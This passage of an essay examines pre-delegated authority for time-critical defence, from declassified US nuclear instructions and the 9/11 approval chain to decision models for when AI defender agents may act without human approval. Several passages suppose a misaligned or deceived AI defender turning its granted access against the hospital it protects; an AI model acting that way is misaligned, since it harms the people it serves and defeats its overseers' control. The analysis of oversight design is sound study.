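# Pre-delegated authority and standing rules for time-critical defence, from nuclear weapons to AI defenders

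## What pre-delegated authority is and why approval takes time

Pre-delegation means that a leader, before a crisis, permits a named subordinate to take a specified action if stated conditions hold. Governments have used it where an attack could be over before anyone reached the person who normally approves a response. The best-documented examples concern American nuclear weapons. Commanders who defend computer networks have since faced the same problem, and it now arises for AI systems that might be used for defence.

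In the mid-1950s the United States feared a surprise attack by Soviet bombers, and nobody could use a nuclear weapon without the president's explicit permission. In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers led by MIT president James Killian warned that the time left after radar detected the bombers would be so short and hectic that officers might never get that permission, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). It asked for advance authority. On April 18, 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower signed an authorisation that let military officials fire nuclear air defence weapons in certain emergencies without further permission.

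The following year a magazine asked General Earle Partridge, who ran the Continental Air Defense Command, whether he needed the president's permission to use one of these rockets. Partridge said he did, but that the president had already given it. He would not have to wire Washington, though he expected to be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off". Under pre-delegation, the president still makes the decision, but makes it in advance, without knowing when anyone will fire or at what.

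### How pre-delegation differs from its neighbours

Leaders delegate all the time. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers compare nuclear and cyber command. They point out that a president who could not delegate would get little done, and that for centuries naval commanders sailed with orders about what to do while out of contact. Ordinary delegation mostly covers work the leader does not want to do personally. Pre-delegation in the strict sense covers a decision that the leader normally keeps and hands over only under stated conditions.

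Under pre-delegation, the leader keeps formal authority, unlike in presidential succession, where every presidential power passes to another official. Pre-delegation also differs from devolution of command, in which military command would pass down a list of people as those above them died or lost contact. Feaver and Geers worry that devolution could leave the country with several presidents at once if someone presumed lost regained contact.

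A standing authority is a permission that stays in force until someone withdraws it, so its holder doesn't need new approval for each use. Most pre-delegations are standing authorities, but the term also covers many permissions that are not pre-delegations. For example, a network administrator may block malicious traffic on any working day, even when there is no crisis and a manager is available to approve it. Standing rules of engagement, which set out when military forces may use force in peace and war, apply to whole forces rather than to a few named commanders.

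Full automation goes further than pre-delegation by removing the person who must judge, at the moment of use, whether the conditions hold. The system acts when its sensors register those conditions. Feaver and Geers suspect that some cyber attacks move too fast even for a pre-authorised human, and they expect political leaders to accept automatic responses fairly easily so long as these are defensive. However, American policy bars AI from making the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*.

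The authority to use a weapon also differs from the ability to use it. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019), a paper on nuclear command and control, argues that every nuclear state at some point gives up exclusive control of the ability to use its weapons, whatever it has said about the authority. Pre-delegation usually gives a commander both, because it has to work when all contact with the leader is lost, and a coded lock that only the leader can open would prevent that. Feaver and Geers conclude that a commander with pre-delegated authority will necessarily be able to make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone further down the chain, which means that the conditions on that authority work only if the commander chooses to follow them.

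### The parts of a standing authority

Anyone who grants standing authority, whether to a general or to software, has to settle the same questions. Some grants leave a few of them open, and problems often start with those gaps.

| Part | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Holder | Who may act |
| Trigger | What condition must hold first |
| Permitted action | What the holder may do, and how much of it |
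| Permitted targets | Against whom or what, and where |
| Duty to call | How hard the holder must try to reach a superior before acting |
| Sub-delegation | Whether the holder may pass the authority to someone the grantor did not name |
| Reporting | Whom the holder must tell afterwards, and how soon |
| Expiry | What ends the authority without a fresh decision |
| Withdrawal | Who can take it back, and how the holder learns of it |

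Declassified papers on the wider nuclear instructions that followed the 1956 authorisation show how hard it can be to define the trigger. A 1958 draft defined an attack as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital military threat. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a review of the draft by the secretary of the National Security Council, pointed out that one of the draft's examples was a single submarine trying to enter a major American harbour submerged. Commanders could therefore disagree about whether to fire on such a submarine, depending on whether they followed the definition or the example.

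The duty to call for approval can vary with the harm at stake. According to a 1964 summary for President Lyndon Johnson by his national security adviser (Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*), commanders could skip the call if they were stopping an imminent attack by air or sea and the delay would defeat them, but they could then hit only military targets in the air or at sea. Before retaliating against the Soviet Union, they had to make every effort to reach the president.

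The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to try every available means of communication, and allowed him to assume that the United States had been attacked only after he had established that communication was impossible. This made failed calls part of the evidence of an attack, which is risky because equipment also breaks down in peacetime.

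Other papers released to the National Security Archive show that Eisenhower did not want commanders to pass the authority down without his specific approval. A February 1957 draft, summarised in Wellerstein (2020), *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, limited commanders to the size and number of weapons they needed and required an immediate report to the president. The bomber force's instructions, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, made the authority valid only until someone could reach the president or a successor. Feaver and Geers doubt that control would return so easily in a fast-moving crisis. Censors have removed whole pages from several of these papers, so they show more about what the drafters considered than about how the finished instructions would have worked.

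### Where the time goes

An approval chain is the sequence of people or offices that must agree before an action goes ahead. The process has seven steps: detect, identify, report, consult, decide, transmit and act. Each takes time, even when everyone is competent and awake. A missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take half that. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes of that half hour to absorb the information, review the options and choose. The steps before the decision help guard against false warnings of nuclear attack, several of which the United States received during the Cold War.

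The attacks of September 11, 2001 left a minute-by-minute record of an approval chain under real pressure. Under the plan for a hijacking, a request for fighters went up through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages civilian air traffic, to the Pentagon and then the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and approval came back down to the air defence sector that would launch them. The plan provided only for an escort to follow the hijacked aircraft. The table uses times from the 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense* for United Airlines Flight 93, which crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 after its passengers fought the hijackers.

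| Step | United 93 | If the local commander had held advance authority |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 9:28: a controller hears sounds of a struggle | Unchanged |
| Identify | 9:32: the controller hears a hijacker announce a bomb | Unchanged |
| Report | 9:34: word reaches FAA headquarters; 10:07: the air defence sector hears | Shorter, since the warning need reach only the holder |
| Consult | 9:36 to 9:53: FAA officials discuss whether to seek military help | Gone, apart from any duty to call |
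| Decide | 10:10 to 10:15: the vice president authorises fighters to engage | The holder judges whether the trigger has occurred |
| Transmit | 10:31: the authorisation reaches the sector | Gone |
| Act | The sector never passes it to its pilots | Unchanged |

The Commission's staff estimated that if the plane had flown on, it would have reached Washington no earlier than 10:13 and most probably before 10:23. The authorisation reached the sector at least eight minutes after that probable arrival. The officers then did not pass it to the pilots, because they were unsure what the pilots would or should do with it. If the officers had read and rehearsed an instruction beforehand, they might have avoided both the confusion and the wait.

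It would not have found the plane, however, because the sector first heard of the hijacking four minutes after the crash and never located the flight on radar. The first hijacking of the morning, American Airlines Flight 11, shows the same limit more plainly because a general did skip the approval step. When asked to launch fighters, Major General Larry Arnold told the sector commander to go ahead, "and we'd get permission later". The order to launch came at 8:46, the same minute the plane struck the World Trade Center, and the sector still did not know where to send the fighters. Pre-delegation saves the time people spend asking for approval and waiting for an answer, but it does not help a defender who cannot see the attack.

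It is also unclear how much of a check the missing steps would have provided. At about 10:30 the White House shelter received a report of another hijacked aircraft five to ten miles out. The vice president believed he had a minute or two to act and again authorised fighters to engage. The aircraft turned out to be a medical helicopter. He had no better information than anyone below him. A senior decision-maker is a useful check when there is time to ask for more evidence, but two minutes is usually too short for that.

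Meanwhile, a second group of fighters took off from Andrews Air Force Base at the Secret Service's request. Their general understood his instructions to mean "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot with the lead pilot. The president and vice president told the Commission they had not known that these fighters were in the air. This too was delegation for an emergency, but it was improvised over the telephone, its trigger was vague, and the president had not named the person who held the authority.

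### Where the action lands

How much a defender needs to know before acting depends on the kind of action. Containment is defensive action inside systems the defender is responsible for, such as isolating a computer or revoking a password. It does not require knowing who the attacker is. When malicious code turned up on US military networks in 2008, the Pentagon banned removable flash drives worldwide, though investigators never established exactly who was behind it. Feaver and Geers say cyber pre-delegation may be unnecessary for containment, since system administrators already have the authority. Containment can still hurt people if the isolated computer was running something they needed.

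Self-defence by force stops an attack that is under way or about to begin. The defender has to recognise the attack and find what is carrying it out, but can work out later who ordered it.

Retaliation targets whoever was responsible for an attack, so it depends on attribution, meaning knowing who that was. Feaver and Geers observe that ballistic missiles can be traced to their source, while the trail of a cyber attack commonly ends at a hacked and abandoned computer, and the attacker may plant evidence against someone else. They would require firm attribution before any significant retaliation. They also think a serious cyber counterattack takes so much planning that advance permission would save little time.

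Acting on someone else's territory or network raises a further problem, because the people who live there or own the machines have not agreed to it. Eisenhower worried about nuclear air defence weapons that threatened the territory of allies. A computer sending malicious traffic may belong to an innocent hospital. When American authorities dismantled the Coreflood network of hijacked computers in 2011, they had to get each owner's permission before removing the malware from their machine.

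This last category overlaps with the others, since a defender can strike back in self-defence on a third party's network. Self-defence can also be hard to distinguish from retaliation. Lay noticed that the 1958 draft let commanders hit all elements of an attacking force, including those inside Soviet bloc territory. He warned that with long-range weapons, such defence might become equivalent to retaliation. Feaver and Geers conclude that advance authority in cyberspace will most likely cover defence. They allow for a strike on a foreign computer if the harm would otherwise be irreparable and either the computer's government will not help or there is no time to ask it.

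### AI attackers and AI defenders

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and taking actions. With the right access, an agent guarding a company's network can read the logs, notice an intruder, lock an account and disconnect a machine. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its legitimate overseers intend, and an aligned AI defender is an aligned agent whose job is to protect people or systems. The attacker could be a misaligned AI, which pursues aims that its developers and overseers did not intend, or an obedient AI working for a criminal or a hostile state.

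A hostile AI needs nobody's permission, so it can go from one step to the next as fast as its tools respond. A defender that works for a hospital or a ministry may spot the intrusion within seconds and then have to wait for an administrator to answer the phone, and the wait could last longer than the attack. Pre-delegation is the obvious remedy, and for containment it looks like a modest extension of what administrators already do.

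The difficulty is whether the holder can be trusted. Eisenhower gave his authority to a small number of senior officers and relied on their integrity, because little else in the arrangement held them to its terms. An AI defender that can disconnect machines can do so whether or not the trigger has occurred. If it misreads the trigger, it will do damage as quickly as it would have responded to a real attack. If it is misaligned, or an attacker deceives it, it could use the access the hospital gave it against the hospital. Whether to grant advance authority therefore depends on how much harm would come from waiting, how much would come from a wrong or disloyal action, and how likely each is.

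## Theory: when acting first beats waiting for approval

Waiting for approval gives a real attack more time to succeed, but acting at once removes the chance for an approver to recognise a false alarm. A short calculation shows when each choice is better.

Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, and F the chance that a real attack succeeds before approval arrives. L is the loss if it does. C is the cost of acting on a false alarm, and q is the chance that the approver would catch a false alarm. Assume for now that acting at once averts the loss, that acting costs nothing when the attack is real, and that approvers never refuse a real case. The losses are then:

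| | Alarm is real (chance p) | Alarm is false (chance 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | C |
| Ask first | FL | (1 − q)C |

Weighting each entry by its chance gives an expected loss of (1 − p)C for acting at once and pFL + (1 − p)(1 − q)C for asking. Acting at once is therefore better when

pFL > (1 − p)qC

The left side is the loss that delay would allow, and the right side is the needless harm that the approver would have prevented. False alarms that the approver would have missed cancel, because they do the same harm whether or not the defender waits. Solving for p shows that the defender should act without waiting once p exceeds qC / (FL + qC).

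Suppose L is 50, F is 0.8 and q is 0.9. Isolating one of the defender's own servers might do 1 unit of harm if the alarm is false. The threshold is then 0.9/40.9, or about 0.02, so a one-in-forty chance of a real attack is enough. Disabling a computer system in another country might do 200 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 180/220, or about 0.82. An alarm with an even chance of being real would easily justify isolating the server, but the defender should ask for approval before disabling the foreign system.

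It is easy to overestimate p when real attacks are rare. Suppose one event in a thousand on a network is a real attack, and a detector flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless events. Only about 9% of the alarms are then real. That is high enough to justify acting first on the server, but far too low for the foreign system. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should hand a decision to a person, derives a similar threshold by weighing the harm from an error against the reviewer's time. If an error is ten times as bad as using that time, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 90% sure. That calculation doesn't include an attacker, so it leaves out the risk of losing the server while waiting for an answer.

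### When the assumptions fail

Acting at once doesn't always prevent the loss. On September 11 the air defence sector could not find United 93, so permission to shoot would not have helped. If immediate action fails with chance m, and F now means the total chance of loss after waiting, then F − m replaces the earlier F. With m at 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.06 for the server and 0.92 for the foreign system. Once m reaches F, acting early no longer reduces the chance of loss.

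The assumption that acting has no cost when the attack is real matters more. It fits a cost that arises only if the alarm is false, such as a diplomatic crisis over an unprovoked strike. But if the foreign system also runs a hospital, disabling it hurts patients whether or not the alarm is real. If the whole cost arises either way, and the defender doesn't act when approval comes too late, L − C replaces L in the rule. This barely changes the server threshold, but it means that an action that costs 200 is never worth taking to prevent a loss of 50, however certain the alarm.

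Approvers sometimes refuse to authorise a response to a real attack. Let F be the chance that an attack succeeds before they decide, and r the chance that they refuse. If every refused attack goes on to succeed, the total chance of success is F + (1 − F)r. When F is 0.8 and r is 0.25, refusals raise the chance of success only to 0.85, because most attacks succeed before anyone can refuse. Refusals matter much more when approval usually arrives in time. With the same r and an F of 0.1, they raise the chance of success to 0.325.

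F also treats an attack as all or nothing. IDA, an American defence research institute, judges the urgency of a nuclear decision by whether waiting would worsen the country's position or remove an option. A slow theft of data worsens the position every minute it continues, so in that case FL is best read as the extra damage the delay allows.

The value of q depends on the circumstances. It was close to zero when the vice president had two minutes to judge an aircraft that turned out to be a medical helicopter. It can also fall as workload rises, as Turan (2026) assumed in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, in a simulation where tired reviewers approved dangerous actions. A low q makes acting at once look better than asking, but doing nothing may be better than either, so a poor approver is not by itself a reason to give the power to someone else. In the foreign system example, if q is 0.5, p is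 0.75 and an unopposed attack always succeeds, the average loss is 50 from acting at once, 55 from asking and 37.5 from ignoring the alarm.

An approver's information matters as much as their reasoning. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act, switch itself off or leave the choice to a person. The robot does better to leave the choice to the person if the person is fairly rational and the robot is unsure what they want. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that always asking can be worse, even when the person is perfectly rational, if each side sees something the other doesn't. In its example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which versions the deletion code works on. The best plan is for the assistant to run older code at once and ask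 only about modern code.

A defender may use a standing authority thousands of times, and one error can cause others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed mistakes spread through its later actions. The best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 78% when the expected harm from one unreviewed action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, 8% when the harm is four-fifths of that cost, and zero when the harm exceeds it. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from data. The model also leaves out attacks that succeed during a review, so it understates how often a defender should act without review when an attack can succeed within minutes.

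### Always and never

Nuclear planners faced the same trade-off with much higher stakes. As Narang recounts, the political scientist Peter Feaver called it the always/never problem: a state needs its weapons to always work when it wants to use them and never go off otherwise. Failures of "always" correspond to pFL, the loss from responding too late. Failures of "never" include false alarms, but also accidents and officers firing without permission when there is no alarm. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, unusually strict civilian control, which makes even a well-judged launch troubling if a general made a choice that belonged to the president.

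Under assertive control, leaders keep control of the means of using the weapons, for instance through coded locks. Under delegative control, commanders can fire the weapons without the leaders. Assertive control guards against unauthorised use but may leave the weapons useless if the leaders die or lose contact. Delegative control keeps the weapons usable in that situation but guards less well against unauthorised use. Feaver and Geers treat pre-delegation as a form of delegative control, which favours "always" (the weapons can be used whenever they are needed) at the expense of "never" (they are not used without authorisation) and of civilian control.

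Narang treats the choice as largely one of timing, since a state can keep tight control of its weapons in peacetime and loosen it as a crisis worsens. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that nuclear use becomes more likely when lower-level commanders can use the weapons early in a crisis, even if neither side crosses a declared red line.

The number of people who must agree moves a system along the same scale. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models a coalition that votes on whether to retaliate. Suppose each of four approvers would vote to respond to 80% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms, and each judges independently. The model's formula then gives:

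| Votes needed | Real attacks answered | False alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of four | 99.8% | 34% |
| Three of four | 82% | 0.4% |
| All four | 41% | 0.01% |

The bottom row represents an approval chain in which everyone must agree. Such a chain almost never acts on a false alarm, but it misses more than half of real attacks, even before counting the delay. In Aambø's simulations of four-member coalitions, a majority vote usually struck the best balance, and letting one member decide alone did worst. However, Aambø concedes that real approvers share intelligence and influence each other, so their errors would overlap and extra votes would filter out fewer false alarms. Collecting three votes also takes longer than collecting one, and the model doesn't account for time.

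### How far to trust the holder

Economists study delegation as a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a president, hands decisions to an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. In the classical model, which Bengt Holmström published in 1977, the principal can use the agent's information only by allowing some discretion, which the agent will use partly for its own ends (summarised in Ball and Gao, 2023).

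Suppose, as a simple model, that the right strength of response varies from case to case, and that the harm from an error is the square of its size. A president who decides without the commander's information typically misses by 10 units, causing 100 units of harm. A commander who sees the situation perfectly but always responds 4 units too strongly causes only 16. Delegating is better until the commander's bias reaches 10. This is why principals delegate more to agents who share their aims, a result that political scientists call the ally principle. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) similarly finds that when an algorithm informs a human decision-maker, the principal never does worse with a better-aligned agent. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) warn in *Spatial Models of Delegation* that most such models share a few standard assumptions, and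 that researchers had not worked out how much the results depend on them.

Approvers also have their own aims. An administrator who will be blamed for an outage, but not for a theft that began before their shift, may refuse approval too often. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information* shows that when the human's aims differ from the principal's, always requiring a human in the loop can make decisions worse for some of the people affected.

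The main worry with an AI defender is a small chance of something much worse than bias. Suppose a hospital's defender receives 100 alarms a year, a tenth of them real, and may isolate servers, with the same losses as in the earlier example. Acting at once reduces losses by an average of 3.19 per alarm, or about 320 a year. If a misaligned defender could use the same access to cause a loss of 100,000, granting the authority is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of that is below about 0.3%. Testing could hardly show that the chance is that low. It is probably easier to limit the defender's access, which would reduce the harm it could do if it were misaligned.

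The grantor must also choose between precise rules and discretion. Anyone can check afterwards whether a holder followed a precise rule, and a biased holder has little room to bend it. But a precise rule also prevents the holder from using the judgement that was the reason for delegating, and nobody can list every attack in advance. Feaver and Geers think nuclear instructions had to balance stated conditions with some implied flexibility. They expect cyber authority to need looser terms because methods of attack change quickly.

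*Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) describes how a principal can let an agent use its judgement without knowing the agent's aims. When the agent must make many decisions, the principal can fix the total with a quota or a budget and let the agent choose the cases. A defender that would prefer to isolate twenty servers a week, but must isolate exactly five, picks the five most suspicious. In Frankel's model, every type of agent then behaves as if it shared the principal's aims. The method works only if the agent wants to use the quota on the worst cases. A saboteur would isolate five healthy servers, although the quota would still limit the damage.

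### An adversary who knows the trigger

An adversary who knows the trigger can change p, which the analysis so far has treated as given. If a defender disconnects any server that shows a certain pattern of traffic, an intruder can fake the pattern and make the defender cause the outage. If the defender is authorised to act against foreign computers, the intruder can route an attack through an innocent country's network and provoke a strike on that network. An adversary can also stay below the threshold, for example by stealing nine hundred files in an hour when the trigger is a thousand.

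Under this rule, acting at once is better than asking first as long as there are fewer than FL/qC false alarms for each real one. That limit is about 44 for the server and about 0.2 for the foreign system. In the second case, an adversary can make standing authority a mistake by faking one alarm for every four or five real attacks.

Defenders can keep the threshold secret, so that a thief who doesn't know whether the limit is 90 files or 900 has to be more careful. But an adversary can find the threshold by probing, because each response or silence narrows the range, and this is especially easy against software that always responds the same way. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the threshold is sensible.

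Randomisation makes probing less useful. The defender responds to some randomly chosen activity below the threshold, so the attacker cannot rely on any level being safe. However, the defender will sometimes act on weak evidence or fail to act on strong evidence, and must explain afterwards that a random draw decided it. Aambø considers randomised rules very unlikely to be viable for retaliation. They look more reasonable for deciding which suspicious accounts to inspect, where a wrong choice wastes a few minutes.

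The strongest reply is to limit the authority to actions that are easy to reverse. A faked alarm then gains the adversary very little, even if the adversary knows everything. Feaver and Geers make a related case for pre-delegating defensive nuclear weapons before offensive ones. Defensive weapons are useful only for a very short time (a high F), and their unauthorised use might have milder consequences (a lower C), though these warheads would still have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada. The harm from easily reversed actions still adds up if an adversary can trigger them at will. Isolating one hospital server may do 1 unit of harm, but isolating the last working one does far more, so the holder of the authority also needs a limit on the total harm.

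These measures do not stop a thief who patiently steals amounts too small to set off the trigger. Ordinary review has to deal with those thefts, and it has time to do so.

### How standing authority can deter an attack

An adversary can also attack the approval chain. Killing the president or cutting the telephone lines pushes F close to 1 for any commander who has to ask for approval. Standing authority removes the adversary's gain from such an attack, because the commander who holds it can still respond. Feaver and Geers count this as the main benefit of nuclear pre-delegation.

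In Aambø's model, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of retaliation, R, is below G/(G + K), where G is the attacker's gain if nobody retaliates and K is its loss if somebody does. With G at 100 and K at 900, that limit is 0.1. If a strike has a 95% chance of killing everyone who can order retaliation, R is 0.05 and the strike is worthwhile. If the surviving commanders already have authority to retaliate and would use it nine times in ten, R stays at about 0.9 and the strike is not worthwhile.

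The same reasoning applies to a hospital network, even when the defender threatens no punishment. An intruder might first lock out the administrators, but would gain little if the defender could isolate servers without them. This matters against an AI attacker because the threat of retaliation may not deter it.

Pre-delegated authority can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) likens a state that secretly automates its response to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window, because the state has given up its flexibility without the other side noticing. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) therefore favours commitments, such as laws or automated algorithms, that turn a state's resolve into costly actions an adversary can see. However, Feaver and Geers observe that while revealing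 some information helps deterrence, revealing too much helps the enemy defeat the system. A government can partly reconcile these aims by announcing that an authority exists and would survive an attack on the country's leaders, while keeping the exact trigger secret.

The Soviet Union built Dead Hand to guarantee nuclear retaliation. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the system looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and then checked for a link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz also tested whether automation makes threats more believable, in one study of British members of parliament and two of the public. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear use if NATO helped. All three studies found some sign that automated threats were more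 credible or effective than threats a human would carry out, but the results were inconsistent. The evidence is also limited because respondents were reacting to a hypothetical scenario, and the threat in it protected an invasion. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a device meant to guarantee retaliation could also serve aggression.

North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the leader's command and control, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. The constitution that became public in May 2026 lets Kim Jong Un delegate nuclear use to the state nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) judges that this provision probably makes existing plans public, partly for foreign audiences. The Institute for the Study of War, in *North Korea's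 Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026), questions how willing Kim would be to delegate in practice, and suggests that a more secure deterrent could embolden the country to provoke its neighbours.

A state can seek the same effect without delegating by ensuring that a lawful successor survives. In July 2026 President Donald Trump suggested that he had left standing orders to destroy Iran if it killed him. The vice president would take command at once and could decide otherwise, according to Gulf News' *JD Vance would have final say on US response to Iran*. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), which examines nuclear strikes from orbit against American leaders, recommends considering how to convince an adversary that a successor with launch authority would survive.

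Iran is the closest thing to a real test, though with conventional weapons. In 2005, its Revolutionary Guards introduced a doctrine that let regional units keep fighting without higher command. Iran had still not put it into effect in June 2025, when Israel killed senior commanders and Iranian missile fire became less coordinated, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026). In February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader on the first day of the next war. This time Iran used the doctrine, and its operations continued on several fronts. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the units were following "general instructions given to them in advance" (The National, 2026). Dispersed authority kept the forces working, but it had not prevented the strikes. The attackers may have doubted that the doctrine would work, since Iran had not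 used it the year before, or they may have thought the gains would be worth the retaliation.

It also weakened central control. That March, Iranian drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman and injured a worker. The Jerusalem Post reported that Araghchi said the attacks in Oman were "not our choice". A foreign minister has good reason to disown such a strike, so his statement doesn't prove that the units acted against their leaders' wishes. But Oman had no easy way to tell whether Tehran had chosen the target.

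## Declassified records: advance authority to use nuclear weapons

Since the 1990s the US government has released enough drafts, minutes and memoranda to reconstruct much of the arrangement that gave American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons between 1956 and 1968. Before that, historians could only guess how much freedom those commanders had, as Omani officials had to guess about Tehran's units. The papers are good evidence of what presidents intended and what worried them, but much weaker evidence of how the arrangement would have worked in a war, since no commander ever used the authority.

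### From shooting down bombers to retaliation

The 1956 authorisation covered only defence against air attack over the United States, its possessions and the coastal approaches, plus something that censors have removed from the document. But the air defence weapons it applied to made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal by 1961, according to the historian Christopher Bright, whose findings the National Security Archive published.

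On May 22, 1957, Eisenhower approved a much broader text. According to Lay's review, it added defence against attack from the sea, defence of American forces abroad and in international waters, and retaliation after a nuclear attack on the continental United States. Adding retaliation changed the nature of the arrangement, because retaliation cannot undo the attack that prompts it.

Before the new text could take effect, the Defense Department had to write instructions, the State Department had to agree to them, and the president had to approve them. Eisenhower approved them on December 3, 1959, just over two and a half years later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume X, National Security Policy*, part of the State Department's official documentary history.

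Concern about allies caused some of the delay. In June 1958 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that the instructions were bound to leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even expel American forces (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). The drafters responded by making the authority to defend forces abroad subject to any agreement with the host country. Lay noticed that this loosened the rule for one kind of use, which censors have hidden. The earlier wording had required the host's consent, but now the commander needed it only if an agreement demanded it.

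### What Eisenhower tried to pin down

Eisenhower also delayed the instructions, because he repeatedly found the conditions for using nuclear weapons too loose. His aides brought him a version to approve on December 19, 1958, and the minutes are in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. He asked whether the authority applied only if the enemy had used nuclear weapons. His special assistant, Gordon Gray, explained that it covered any attack, nuclear or otherwise, that threatened to destroy American forces overseas.

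Eisenhower then asked how the text would apply if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier. Would the commander suddenly decide that he had to destroy targets on land to keep the rest of the force safe? He also brought up the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, and said he did not want anyone to treat that sort of incident as a major attack on the fleet. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, answered that the paper set out only principles and that each commander would get separate instructions for the president to approve. Eisenhower kept the paper to study and did not sign it that day.

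Under the final instructions, commanders could respond with nuclear weapons to an attack on forces overseas only if it fell on "major" forces "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective", according to a National Security Archive press release (2001). This was stricter than the drafts, but commanders still had to judge the enemy's intention from the opening of an attack. The instructions also still allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack. Burr gives the example of Warsaw Pact troops overwhelming American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons. The American commander in Europe could then have used nuclear weapons first, which was consistent with NATO planning at the time.

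Lay had found another weak point in the 1958 draft, which let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet bloc. He asked whether, during fighting in the Middle East, the craft might belong to a country there instead. Censors have cut so much of the final text that nobody outside government can tell whether the drafters dropped the assumption.

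The instructions contained some protection against mistakes. In the copy that the State Department published, the head of the bomber force had to ensure that he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", although the legible parts of the text include no procedure for doing this. According to the State Department's copy of his orders, the Atlantic commander had to tell his bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. Recall is a valuable safeguard in a pre-delegated strike because commanders might learn after take-off that the president is alive. It lost most of its value as missiles replaced bombers, because missiles can't be recalled after launch.

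Eisenhower seems to have accepted that careful wording was not enough, and he relied on a few people he trusted to understand what he meant. In November 1959 he told Thomas Gates, the next deputy defence secretary, that he wanted to avoid "giving license" to the commanders, and asked Gates to meet them in person so that they would be of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the instructions.

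### How far down the authority went

That reliance made sub-delegation a serious concern. The 1957 authorisation let its holders pass it down, where necessary, to the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. Even that worried Eisenhower, who remarked in June 1958 that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but conceded that the need for speed might require more delegation. By December, according to the National Security Archive, he was insisting that an officer such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe should not receive the authority without specific presidential approval.

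He also wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. This limited the risk of a leak, but it also meant lower-ranking officers could not check whether a general who ordered a launch had the authority to do so.

Daniel Ellsberg's account of the Pacific suggests that the limits did not hold, though no released document confirms the central part of it. Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was an analyst at the RAND Corporation in 1959 when he joined a task force studying nuclear command for Admiral Harry Felt, the head of Pacific Command. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, he writes that on Okinawa he saw single-pilot fighter-bombers ready to take off at ten minutes' notice with bombs of 1.1 megatons each, about half the explosive power of all the bombs of the Second World War.

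*The Doomsday Machine Summary* quotes Ellsberg as writing that Eisenhower had secretly let his theatre commanders start nuclear attacks in various circumstances, including a loss of communications with Washington, and that they had passed this power to subordinates with his authorisation. *Minor officers ’had N-attack authority’*, on Papers Past, reports an example Ellsberg gave at a news conference during Jimmy Carter's presidency. In 1960, he said, a major at Kunsan in South Korea had 12 planes, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb, with targets in Russia and China, and "felt he could order these planes into action". Ellsberg added that he had seen an authority for the Pacific commander in Eisenhower's handwriting.

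His account deserves to be taken seriously because he was there, it was his job to ask, and he spoke publicly about secret delegation to theatre commanders some two decades before the released documents confirmed it. However, the released minutes show Eisenhower resisting delegation to lower ranks. The account and the minutes could both be accurate if Pacific commanders went further than Eisenhower knew, or if he approved something that remains classified. The major may also have believed he had a power that nobody had given him. Even then, he could have launched an attack if his pilots obeyed, because coded locks did not yet exist.

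Ellsberg says that communications with Washington failed in the Pacific every day. If so, a loss of contact was almost worthless as a sign of war. Even if a real attack came once in ten years, fewer than one outage in 3,600 would coincide with it. A commander needed some other proof of an attack, and his decision depended on how hard he looked for it.

### Kennedy and Johnson keep the instructions

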